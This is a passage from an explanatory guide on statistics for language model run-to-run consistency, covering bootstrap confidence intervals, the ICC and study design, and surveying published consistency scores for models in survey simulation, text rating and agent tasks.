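Ten runs give 45 correlations, one for each pair of runs. Bootstrapping these correlations, or dividing their standard deviation by √45, gives an interval that is far too narrow, because both methods treat them as 45 independent measurements. They come from only ten runs, all on the same questions. If those questions happen to be unusually varied, every correlation will be too high, and comparing more pairs won't reveal the error.

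With 100 questions, a true ICC of 0.60 and normally distributed answers, the 45 correlations would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.05. This shortcut therefore gives an interval of 0.60 ± 0.015. The correct interval is about 0.60 ± 0.075, five times as wide.

Brain researchers face the same problem when they correlate each person's scan with every other person's. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* says that these correlations aren't independent, because each person contributes to many pairs, and that ordinary parametric tests should never be used on them.

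### How often the intervals contain the true score

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Researchers measure it using simulations because they need a population whose true value is known.

In July 2026, the job-search company Indeed published a comparison of bootstrap methods for repeated model runs. The comparison simulated a model that sorted items into four categories and was right 70% of the time. In one set of 2,000 trials, the model answered 200 questions five times each, and Indeed computed Cohen's kappa between its answers and the true labels. Every interval came from 5,000 resamples.

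| Method | Coverage (target 95%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | 94.3% | 0.080 |
| Cluster bootstrap with BCa correction | 94.8% | 0.080 |
| Hierarchical: questions, then runs within each | 98.7% | 0.105 |
| One randomly chosen run per question drawn | 100% | 0.171 |
| Majority answer per question | 0% | 0.121 |

The hierarchical intervals are too wide because the five answers to a question already contain noise, and redrawing the answers adds that noise again. Indeed's results for accuracy confirm this. The simulated ICC was 0.025, so the average of five runs has a variance of 0.025 + 0.975/5 = 0.22, as a fraction of the total variance. Redrawing the runs adds another 0.8 × 0.975/5 = 0.156. The hierarchical intervals should be √(0.376/0.22) = 1.31 times as wide as the cluster intervals, which matches the reported widths of 0.0776 and 0.0592. When the ICC is higher,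 there is less noise to count twice, and the two methods give intervals of more similar width.

The majority-answer version failed because it scored the majority vote of several runs instead of a single run. If a model picks the right one of two labels 70% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. An interval around 78% is correct only if the system takes that majority vote instead of calling the model once.

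Indeed's simulation measured kappa against true labels, not correlations between runs. Each answer was compared with a fixed label, so an answer repeated in a resample was never compared with itself. In a between-run score it could be, which would shift the hierarchical bootstrap upwards too, so its 98.7% coverage may not hold.

Older simulations tested scores closer to those used for consistency, although most of them dealt with human raters or ordinary pairs of variables. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha in 81 scenarios, with 3, 5 or 10 raters and 50, 100 or 200 subjects. They resampled whole subjects with all their ratings, which is the same as the cluster bootstrap. The bootstrap intervals had close to 95% coverage for both scores, especially with 200 subjects, and somewhat lower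 coverage with three raters than with five or ten. The standard formula-based interval for Fleiss' kappa did badly even with 1,000 subjects.

Widely available SPSS and SAS macros use a different bootstrap for alpha, proposed by Krippendorff. It resamples from the table of answer pairs instead of resampling whole subjects, and it keeps the expected disagreement fixed. In Zapf and colleagues' trials with 100 subjects, its median coverage was 60%. Readers therefore need to know which bootstrap a report used, and "bootstrapped alpha" alone doesn't tell them.

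The closest test for Spearman's correlation is in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data* (Ruscio, 2008). Ruscio simulated variables with four or five categories, in samples of 25 to 200 cases, with true correlations up to 0.90. The BCa bootstrap had acceptable coverage, defined as between 93.65% and 96.35%, in 90% of 176 conditions, compared with 56 to 67% for three formula-based intervals. The formulas did worst when correlations were high, as consistency scores tend to be. The bootstrap was erratic mainly in samples of 25.

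Pearson's correlation may need more questions. DelosReyes and Padilla (2021), in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap*, found that the intervals performed acceptably if at least one of the two variables was normally distributed or the sample had more than 200 cases. Ratings on a five-point scale are not normally distributed in either run, so they would need more than 200 questions to meet these conditions.

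Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, show that the cluster bootstrap estimates the variance consistently, meaning that the error vanishes as the number of clusters grows. Their result extends to functions of the between-cluster and within-cluster sums of squares, such as the ICC, but gives no guarantee for small samples. Ukoumunne, Davison and colleagues (2003), in *Non-parametric bootstrap confidence intervals for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, ran simulations and found that the standard bootstrap intervals contained the true ICC too rarely with ten clusters, and that coverage came close to 95% only with 50.

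None of these simulations tested the mean pairwise correlation over three or more runs, but it estimates the same ratio as the ICC, so it should behave similarly. Intervals from fewer than about 50 questions are hard to trust, but around 200 questions should be enough.

### Percentile and BCa intervals

The percentile interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the resampled scores. This works well when the resampled scores spread evenly around the observed score. When the observed correlation is high, the resampled scores have a long tail below it but can't go far above it, because a correlation can't exceed 1.

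The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses the same resamples but cuts them at different percentiles:

$$\text{lower} = \Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a(z_0-1.96)}\right) \qquad \text{upper} = \Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+1.96}{1-a(z_0+1.96)}\right)$$

Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a percentile. The term $z_0$ depends on how many resampled scores lie below the observed score, and is zero if exactly half do. The acceleration, *a*, reflects skewness. To compute *a*, the software leaves out one question at a time, with all its runs, and recomputes the score. If $z_0$ and *a* are both zero, the formulas return 2.5% and 97.5%.

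Ruscio gives an example with 50 cases and an observed Spearman correlation of 0.72. With $z_0$ = −0.085 and *a* = −0.038, the formulas give the 1.1th and 95.2th percentiles, which moves the interval down from 0.53–0.86 to 0.49–0.84. Only the corrected interval contains the true correlation of 0.50, though one sample is weak evidence for the correction.

The gain from BCa is usually small. In Indeed's simulation, it raised the coverage for kappa by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points and made no measurable difference for accuracy. BCa estimates its two corrections from the same data, so they are least reliable in small, skewed samples, where they matter most. It is a sensible default for correlations, but it can't make an interval based on only 15 questions reliable.

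### Scores near 1 and undefined resamples

An interval of the form "score plus or minus a margin" can extend above 1, the highest possible correlation. For example, the ICC of 0.90 for the eight reviews has a standard error of about 0.06 by the usual large-sample formula, which would put the upper limit at 1.02. A method based on the F distribution keeps the interval from exceeding 1 and gives 0.72 to 0.98, but it assumes that the ratings are normally distributed. Percentile intervals can't exceed 1 either.

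Bootstrap intervals fail in a different way when all the runs are identical. Every resample in which the correlation is defined then gives 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, even though a model that gave identical answers to 100 questions could still give different answers to the next one. BCa doesn't help, because no resampled score lies below the observed one and $z_0$ becomes infinite. A simple rule handles this case: if none of *n* randomly chosen questions shows a disagreement, the 95% upper limit for the share that would show one in the same number of runs is about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 questions.

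Some resamples have no score. If all eight draws fall on Q1, Q2 and Q3, for example, run C contains only 2s and its correlations are undefined. About one resample in 840, or six in 5,000, makes at least one run constant in this way. Ruscio discarded such resamples and drew new ones, which does no harm when they are this rare.

Resamples with an undefined correlation are common when yes-or-no answers are uneven. If a run has three "yes" answers among 100 questions, a resample misses all three with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or nearly 5%. A 95% interval leaves out about the same share of resamples at its two ends combined, so how the software handles the undefined ones can change the limits. The report should state how many were undefined. If there are more than a handful, an interval for exact agreement is safer, since that score is always defined.

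### Fixed question sets

Sometimes the questions are the full set of interest rather than a sample from a larger one. For example, a personality questionnaire may have 40 official items, and a researcher measuring how consistently a model answers it has no other items to generalize to. The cluster bootstrap still produces an interval, but Indeed advises reading it as a measure of how sensitive the score is to the particular items included. The interval will usually be too wide as an estimate of how much the score would vary across new runs of the same questionnaire.

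The natural unit is then the run. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked models the same questions about compass directions up to 30 times and treated each run's accuracy as one observation. From *n* runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation *s*, they predicted where the mean of *n′* later runs would fall:

$$\bar x \pm t \cdot s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}}$$

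where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a prediction interval, which is wider than a confidence interval because the later runs have noise of their own.

A single run has an accuracy but no consistency score, so the researcher can adjust the method by collecting batches that share no runs and computing one score per batch. Suppose four batches of three runs give mean correlations of 0.88, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87. Their mean is 0.89, their standard deviation is 0.018, and *t* is 3.18, so a fifth batch should score between 0.83 and 0.95. This takes 12 runs, but it doesn't redraw any of them, so no run is paired with itself.

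### Few prompts

A study with three prompts has the same problem as one with three runs. There are 27 ways to redraw the prompts with replacement, and one in nine contains the same prompt three times. When a resample repeats a prompt, any correlation between different prompts will also include that prompt paired with itself.

A better statistical method can't make up for having too few prompts. *Confidence Intervals for Intraclass Correlation in Inter-Rater Reliability* (Rousson, Gasser and Seifert, 2003) describes a similar problem with human raters. When there were only a few raters and they differed in strictness, existing methods gave intervals with a lower limit close to zero, even when reliability was good and the sample of subjects was large. The same shortage of prompts limits estimates of the variance between prompts in generalizability theory.

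Redrawing prompts and questions together can overstate the variance. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* reports that a naive bootstrap over two factors counts one part of the variance three times.

With fewer than about ten prompts, the most honest option is to resample only the questions, keeping each question's results from every prompt and run, and to state that the interval applies only to the prompts tested. Reporting a separate score for each prompt gives readers some idea of how much the wording affects the score.

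### Comparing two models

To compare the consistency of two models on the same questions, the researcher should use the same resampled questions for both models. Each resample gives a difference between the two scores, and the percentiles of these differences form the interval. An unusually varied resample raises both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap does not benefit from this cancellation.

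*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) bootstraps a very small set of 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. It compares raters instead of repeated runs, but the bootstrap is the same. Three trained examiners scored the answers from 0 to 10, and three models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored the same answers. The team redrew the 15 answers 5,000 times and each time computed Krippendorff's alpha for each panel of three.

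| Panel | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three examiners | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.71 |
| Three models | 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.91 |
| Models minus examiners | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.76 |

The paper reports a difference of 0.39, although subtracting the two alphas gives 0.41. The separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference just excludes zero. That interval would have been about 0.88 wide if the panels had scored different sets of answers. Pairing reduced the width to 0.73.

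The examiners' interval covers everything from worse than chance to fairly good agreement. Three of the 15 answers cause most of this width. They reached the right conclusion on one exam question but left out a decisive section of the law, and the grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, the examiners' alpha is 0.73 and the models' is 0.79. The examiners' alpha therefore depends heavily on how often a resample includes them. Of the possible resamples of 15 answers, 3.5% contain none of the three, and 6% contain them six or more times in total.

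Even this wide interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the 15 answers aren't independent. They came from five candidates who each answered the same three exam questions. Both panels had an alpha of 0.75 on two of the questions taken together, and nearly all of the gap came from the third. If the team had resampled whole exam questions, (2/3)³, or 30%, of the resamples would have left out the third question and shown little or no difference between the panels. The result therefore supports a claim about other answers to these three questions, but not the claim that models agree more than examiners do on bar exams in general.

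### How many questions and how many runs

More questions always narrow the interval, roughly with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. More runs help only up to a point. For the average accuracy over *N* questions with *k* runs each, Indeed gives the width as proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{kN}}$$

where ρ is the ICC. If ρ is close to 0, five runs shrink the interval to about 45% of its single-run width. If ρ is 0.89, as it was when Indeed compared two ways of prompting Gemma 3 12B on mathematics questions, five runs should shrink it only to 95%. Repeating a question can't make up for having asked too few different ones.

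The formula changes when the ICC itself is the score. If the answers follow a bell curve and the noise is similar for every question, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx (1-\rho)\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{2}{k(k-1)(N-1)}}$$

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the distance from the score to either end of the interval. For a true ICC of 0.60:

| Questions | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
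|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.26 | ±0.20 | ±0.17 | ±0.15 | ±0.14 |
| 100 | ±0.13 | ±0.10 | ±0.08 | ±0.08 | ±0.07 |
| 400 | ±0.06 | ±0.05 | ±0.04 | ±0.04 | ±0.03 |

With 25 questions, no number of runs can distinguish an ICC of 0.60 from one of 0.70, but with 400 questions, two runs are enough. Intervals are narrower for high scores. For example, an ICC of 0.90 has an interval of about ±0.03 with 100 questions and three runs.

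The formula can also be used to decide how to divide a fixed number of answers between questions and runs. The interval is narrowest when the number of runs is about 1 + 1/ρ, which is 2.1 for an ICC of 0.90, 2.7 for 0.60 and 5 for 0.25. With 500 answers and an ICC of 0.60, ten runs of 50 questions give ±0.11, while three runs of about 167 questions give ±0.08. For most consistency studies, two or three runs of many questions are therefore better than ten runs of a few, provided that new questions are as easy to add as new runs. Where someone has to write or label each question, extra runs may be the only practical option, and Indeed suggests starting with three or five.

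These formulas are for planning. The real interval can be much wider, as it was for the 15 Thai exam answers, if ratings cluster at one end of the scale or a few questions produce most of the disagreement. A pilot with three runs of 50 questions gives a first estimate of the ICC, and bootstrapping the pilot data shows how uncertain that estimate is.

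## How consistent have recent models been when measured this way?

Published consistency scores for language models range from about 0.3 to 0.99. The studies used different tasks, settings and statistics, so a model that scored 0.90 in one study isn't necessarily more consistent than one that scored 0.60 in another. The safest comparisons are between models in the same study.

### Simulated survey respondents

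Survey researchers sometimes describe a person to a model and ask it to answer as that person would. In a consistency study of this kind, each row of the table is one simulated person, and the score measures whether the differences between simulated people stay the same from run to run.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, including their age, education and role, and a questionnaire with 68 questions about work and organisational change. To measure consistency, they had each model fill in the questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 profiles, with a new random seed for every call. They combined the answers into scale scores, such as work engagement, and calculated the one-way ICC of those scores.

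The ICC ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for four models. The median over 31 models was 0.87. These are the results for five of the makers:

| Maker | ICC(1) of scale scores |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 0.93, GPT-5.5 0.87, GPT-5.4-mini 0.67, GPT-5.4-nano 0.56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.93, Claude Opus 4.7 0.91, Claude Opus 4.8 0.90, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.79 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93, Gemma 4 31B 0.92, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.91, Gemini 3 Flash 0.89, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.79, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.73 |
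| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Plus 0.93, Qwen 3.5 397B 0.60 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 0.87, Grok 4.20 (reasoning) 0.79, Grok 4.3 0.75 |

Larger models were more consistent within the GPT-5.4 family, but Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored well above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among models with published sizes, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) scored 0.92, while Qwen 3.5 (397 billion) scored 0.60. Newer versions weren't reliably more consistent either. Qwen improved a great deal from one version to the next, but GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4.

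Differences in temperature make comparisons between models from different makers less certain. The requested temperature was 0.7, but the GPT-5 models and Claude Opus 4.7 ran at their default settings. Temperature probably doesn't explain the drop in consistency from GPT-5.4 to its mini and nano versions, since all three ran at their defaults.

The paper reports no confidence intervals for these ICCs. The large-sample formula from the previous section gives roughly ±0.06 for an ICC of 0.87 with 30 respondents and 20 runs, and about ±0.12 for GPT-5.4-mini, which had 28 respondents with complete data. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini is too large to be chance, but the models with ICCs between 0.87 and 0.93 could easily rank differently with other respondents.

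The ICCs also describe scale scores, which average several answers and so cancel some of the noise. With six answers per scale, an ICC of 0.87 for the scale could correspond to an ICC as low as 0.53 for a single answer. That figure assumes that the noise in the six answers is independent and that all six reflect the same differences between respondents. The single-answer ICC is probably higher, because the model normally wrote all 68 answers in one reply, and a reply that starts too positive may stay too positive throughout.

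Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the repeat test to justify using only one run per respondent in their main comparison of models. This is reasonable for averages over 100 respondents, where most of the noise cancels, but would be riskier for conclusions about individual simulated people. For DeepSeek 3.2, noise makes up 48% of the variance in scale scores, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability to 0.90 would take nine runs.

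Published studies in which people answered the same questionnaires twice gave an average ICC of 0.78, and 23 of the 31 models matched or exceeded it. This comparison favors the models, because people who retake a survey may have changed their minds or had a bad week at work in the meantime, whereas the model gets exactly the same profile every time.

### Comparing people or comparing questions

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė got different results from the same data when they correlated runs across the 68 questions instead of across the respondents. These Spearman correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.96.

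| Model | ICC across respondents | Spearman correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.56 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same correlation across questions, but GPT-5.4-mini is much less consistent about which respondents score high. A model can reliably agree more with "I do my work well" than with "I complain about minor problems" and still be inconsistent about how employees differ from one another. A researcher comparing simulated people needs the ICC across respondents, because the correlation across questions could mislead them.

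Consistency under repetition also didn't predict how a model would react to a change in format. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest correlation across questions of any model, but when the team split the questionnaire into 12 separate calls, one per scale, its scale scores moved by an average effect size of 1.26. This means the average change was larger than the spread of the changes across respondents. With 30 respondents, noise alone would give an effect size of roughly 0.16. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower ICC, but the same split moved its scores by an average effect size of only 0.28.

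Translating the questionnaire from Lithuanian into English had a smaller effect. It changed the average answer to a question by 0.26 points on the answer scale, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. GPT-5.4-mini's averages changed the least, by 0.13 points, despite its low ICC. Averaging over 30 respondents removes most of its noise, so its averages can be stable even though its answers for individual respondents are not.

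### Single survey answers, with intervals

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, measured the consistency of single answers. They gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification of 340 real respondents to a US survey. Each model predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines, ten times each, at temperature 0.2. The table gives ICC(2,1), with 95% intervals in brackets.

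| Model | "Vaccines are safe" (5 points) | Confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety (3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.64) | 0.77 (0.74 to 0.80) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.97) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.98) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.98 (0.98 to 0.98) | 0.98 (0.98 to 0.99) |

The intervals are narrow because the study had many respondents. They are close to the ±0.04 that the large-sample formula gives for an ICC of 0.60 with 340 respondents and ten runs. They apply to other respondents like these, not to other survey questions. GPT-5.4-mini's scores on two questions differ by 0.17 although the respondents and settings were the same, so an interval from one question is a poor guide to the score on another.

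All three models also appear in the Lithuanian study, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67, Gemini 3 Flash 0.89 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.93. GPT-5.4-mini was clearly the least consistent in both studies, which used different questionnaires in different countries. Because the studies are independent, their agreement is better evidence that the models really differ than either study alone. The other two models swapped places, so the studies don't show which of them is more consistent.

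GPT-5.4-mini repeated its answers most of the time, despite an ICC of only 0.60. Over ten runs, its most common answer to the vaccine safety question was "agree" or "strongly agree" for every respondent, so the answers in one run had a variance of only about 0.22. With an ICC of 0.60, that implies a within-question variance of about 0.09, which means that two runs gave different answers for at most 18% of respondents. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used much more of the scale, the same calculation gives a within-question variance of about 0.04 and different answers for at most 9% of respondents. The noise in GPT-5.4-mini's answers was about twice as large, a much smaller gap than the ICCs of 0.60 and 0.97 suggest. When answers are more spread out, the ICC can rise even if precision doesn't improve.

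For most of their analysis, Huang and Lee used the most common answer across runs for each respondent. To check whether noise could have produced their results, they drew one run at random per respondent and repeated this 500 times. They had made 24 comparisons between prompts, based on how closely the predicted distribution of answers matched the real one. All 24 kept the same direction on average across the draws, so single runs would have been enough for conclusions about the whole sample. Agreement with respondents' actual answers was modest for every model, with a weighted kappa between 0.14 and 0.43.

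Small changes in wording affected some answers. When the team corrected a misworded sentence introducing the oversight question, 90 to 93% of the most common answers stayed the same, depending on the model. Some models' overall distribution of answers also changed when the team repeated a prompt one or two months later. On vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini's predictions moved closer to the real distribution and Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved further away. The companies may have updated the models in the meantime, but the study can't distinguish such updates from ordinary variation between runs. Ten runs within a few days would not reveal changes that occur over months.

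### Ratings of texts

Correlations between runs differ more in studies where models rate texts than in the survey studies. Mangiaterra and colleagues had GPT models rate metaphors on how familiar, understandable and easy to picture they were. Hong and colleagues, writing for the data company Dimension Labs, had GPT-4.1 predict baseball fans' ratings from their comments. Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, from their titles and abstracts (*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*).

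| | Metaphors | Fan comments | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 687 | 11,020 | 11,513 |
| Runs | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Scale | mostly 1 to 7 | 0 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Correlation between runs | Spearman 0.97 to 0.99 through the API, 0.66 to 0.91 through the chat interface | Pearson 0.992 | Spearman 0.363 |
| ICC | not reported | not reported | 0.417 |
| Interval for the correlation | none | none | none |

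The missing intervals matter little for the fan comments and the conference papers, because both studies had more than 11,000 texts. They matter more for the metaphors, because some of those correlations came from small subsets. The lowest, 0.66, is for 50 English metaphors rated on how easily they call up a picture. Fisher's z-transformation gives an approximate interval of 0.47 to 0.79 for that value.

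GPT-4.1's ratings of the fan comments were very stable. Two runs gave the same rating for 87% of comments and were within one point for 99.9%, while all three runs agreed for 80.9%. Hong and colleagues conclude that a single run is enough for this task, which seems right. They also argue that any change in the predicted ratings over time must reflect a change in what fans write, not drift in the model. Their test doesn't support that, because three runs of the same model and prompt can't show what would happen after the provider updated the model.

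The conference papers produced by far the lowest correlation, but the model's scores for each paper varied little between runs. The standard deviation of a paper's three scores averaged 0.227 points. Three whole-number scores that aren't all equal have a standard deviation of at least 0.47, so at least 52% of the papers must have received the same score in all three runs.

The correlation was low mainly because the papers' scores were so similar. Only 1.8% of the papers had an average score below 7, and on a smaller test set of 232 papers the model used only five different scores. When nearly every paper gets a 7 or an 8, a one-point change can move a paper past thousands of others in the ranking. The fan comments ranged from delight to fury. The exact agreement and correlation of their predicted ratings together imply a standard deviation of nearly 3 points, so one-point changes barely affected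 the order.

For ranking papers, 0.363 is still the relevant figure, because it describes how well one run's ranking matches another's. Averaging several runs helps, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of 0.417 for one run becomes 0.68 for the average of three. Huang and Zhou tried averaging on the smaller test set, where the correlation with human reviewers' scores rose from 0.40 for a single run to 0.48 for an average of five.

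Human reviewers were not very consistent with each other either. On 8,655 of the submissions, the ICC for a single human reviewer was 0.327, lower than the model's 0.417. But the human figure measures agreement between people with different expertise and opinions, while the model's measures agreement between repeated runs of the same model. For a fairer comparison, the same reviewers would have to score the same papers again after forgetting their first scores.

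### One model, three very different correlations

The metaphor and conference paper studies both used ratings from GPT-4o-mini and both report Spearman correlations between runs, but those correlations cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

| Task and settings for GPT-4o-mini | Spearman correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Metaphors, API, temperature 0, probability-weighted ratings | 0.98 to 0.99 |
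| Metaphors, chat interface | 0.66 to 0.91 |
| Conference papers, API, temperature 0.3, single ratings | 0.363 |

Whether GPT-4o-mini is consistent therefore depends on the task and settings. A third study, *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found an ICC of 0.575 when it scored answers to 29 questions, compared with 0.417 for the conference papers.

The lower metaphor correlations can't be attributed to the chat interface alone, because the study changed several things at once. The API ratings that Mangiaterra and colleagues collected were the probability-weighted averages described earlier, at temperature 0. The chat interface gives single sampled ratings and doesn't let users set the temperature. Both differences should lower the correlation even if the underlying model is identical. To isolate the effect of the interface, a study would have to collect single ratings through the API at the temperature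 the chat product uses.

Consistency also depended on the kind of rating. In the chat interface, ratings of English metaphors had a correlation of 0.91 for how understandable they were, but only 0.68 for familiarity and 0.66 for how easily they call up a picture. Mangiaterra and colleagues had expected poor consistency throughout because earlier research had found GPT models erratic. The API results contradicted that expectation, while the chat results partly confirmed it. Correlations measured through an API are therefore not a reliable guide to the consistency of ratings collected in a chat window.

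### Repeated questionnaire items

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires. The researchers sent one item per request, asked for a single number, and deliberately kept the temperature at 1.0. The random noise this adds weakens the correlations between items, so any pattern that remained would be more convincing.

Single answers to three repeated items matched 70.5% of the time and had a correlation of 0.550, while each model's averaged answers to 35 other items had a correlation of 0.915. This difference does not establish that the models were much more consistent on the 35 items, because the first correlation uses single answers and the second uses averages.

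One reason is that the items differ. The three repeated items are a very small sample, and they may happen to be ones where each model's answers vary between runs or where all the models answer alike. Averaging has a larger effect. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, if single answers correlated at 0.55, averages of nine answers would correlate at 0.92. This assumes that every answer reflects the same lasting difference between models and that the noise is independent. Averaging over 35 items could therefore account for the entire gap, even if the models answered those items as inconsistently as the three repeated ones.

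The 0.550 figure and the 70.5% agreement are better guides to whether a model will give the same reply to "I often feel sad" tomorrow. The 0.915 figure is more useful for checking whether one model tends to give higher answers than another over many items.

### Multiple-choice questions and agents

Multiple-choice studies usually report the share of questions answered consistently, not a correlation. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked openly available models the same questions ten times each. At low temperatures, small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) typically answered 50 to 80% of the questions consistently. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were much more consistent. Models with higher overall accuracy also tended to be more accurate on the questions they answered consistently.

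This fits the GPT-5.4 family, where the smaller versions were also less consistent, but the Gemini results show that a small commercial model can be more consistent than a large one from the same maker. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's benchmark scores at temperature 0 can match exactly between two runs on the same day.

Agents are models that work through a task in several steps, for example by searching the web and reading what they find. Mustahsan and colleagues, whose ICC estimates came up earlier, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test whose questions often require web searches and other tools. They marked each attempt right or wrong and reported ICCs between 0.304 and 0.774. Their estimates leave out the noise correction, but this hardly matters with 64 attempts per question.

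When answers are marked right or wrong, the ICC and the accuracy together determine how often two attempts at the same question get the same mark. If an agent gets half of its attempts right, an ICC of 0.304 means that two attempts would match 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the question made no difference. With an ICC of 0.774, they would match 89% of the time. At the lower ICC, a single attempt is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent can usually solve a particular question.

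A low score is unsurprising for this kind of work, because an agent that opens a different web page at the second step may follow a different path from then on. But the agents' scores can't be ranked directly against the ratings above, because right-or-wrong marks don't show when an agent changes from one wrong answer to another.

The small number of questions also adds uncertainty. GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.561 on 53 questions. The large-sample formula gives an interval of about ±0.10 around that score, though it is only a rough guide when answers are marked right or wrong. This suggests that two agents with ICCs of 0.55 and 0.60 on such a test could easily rank in the opposite order on a new set of questions.

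## When does the correlation give a false picture of precision?

Correlations between runs and the ICC are ratios, so they fall when the questions become more alike, even if the model's answers to each question vary as much as before. Suppose the same model rates eight new reviews, all lukewarm, and gives each one a 3 in run A. Runs B and C differ from run A on the same question numbers and by the same one point as in the original data.

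| Question | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Q2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Q4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Q6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Q8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model is exactly as repeatable as it was on the original, more varied reviews, but most of the scores collapse.

| Score | Varied reviews | Lukewarm reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exact agreement | 67% | 67% |
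| Within-question standard deviation | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ICC(1,1) | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| Correlation of runs A and B | 0.943 | undefined |
| Correlation of runs A and C | 0.937 | undefined |
| Correlation of runs B and C | 0.839 | −0.33 |

The within-question variance is still 0.167. The question means are now all 3 or 3.33, so their variance is only 0.032, and multiplying by three runs gives a between mean square of 0.095. The ICC is (0.095 − 0.167)/(0.095 + 2 × 0.167) = −0.17. The negative value means only that any real differences between the reviews are too small to distinguish from the noise.

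The low ICC correctly indicates that one run of this model can't rank these eight reviews. But it doesn't mean the ratings are imprecise, because the three ratings of each review never differ by more than one point.

The ICC is 0.50 if the standard deviation of the expected answers equals that of the noise, 0.80 if it is twice as large, and 0.90 if it is three times as large, as with the varied reviews (1.22 against 0.41). Choosing different questions can change the ICC even if the noise stays the same. Among the varied reviews, the four most extreme (Q1, Q2, Q7 and Q8) have an ICC of 0.95 and the middle four have an ICC of 0.72, although both groups have an exact agreement of 67% and a within-question standard deviation of 0.41. A test set of rave reviews and furious complaints will therefore give a higher ICC than a random sample of reviews, just as pooling different topics raises the score.

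### The same noise in two groups of people

Medical statisticians described this problem long before anyone measured language models. Two data sets on peak flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out, show it. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) lists two readings on a small meter for each of 17 colleagues and family members, chosen to give a wide range. *Measurement in Health and Disease* (Bland, 2008), a set of lecture notes, lists four readings for each of 28 schoolchildren. The figures below for the first data set are calculated from the published readings.

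| | Schoolchildren | Colleagues and relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within one person (litres per minute) | 19.6 | 19.9 |
| Standard deviation between people (litres per minute) | 57 | 110 |
| ICC | 0.895 | 0.97 |

The noise is almost the same in both groups, but it makes up 10.5% of the variance among the children and only about 3% among the colleagues and relatives, whose lungs differ far more from person to person.

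The children's ICC is also nearly the same as the 0.90 for the varied reviews, which counts as good or excellent under many guidelines. Yet two readings from the same child can easily differ by 50 litres per minute, and the average reading is about 300. Bland notes that researchers seldom use single peak flow readings because they vary so much.

The lecture notes also split a sample of 164 Scottish schoolchildren in two. Researchers had measured how much air each child could blow out in one second, and repeated the test a few weeks later.

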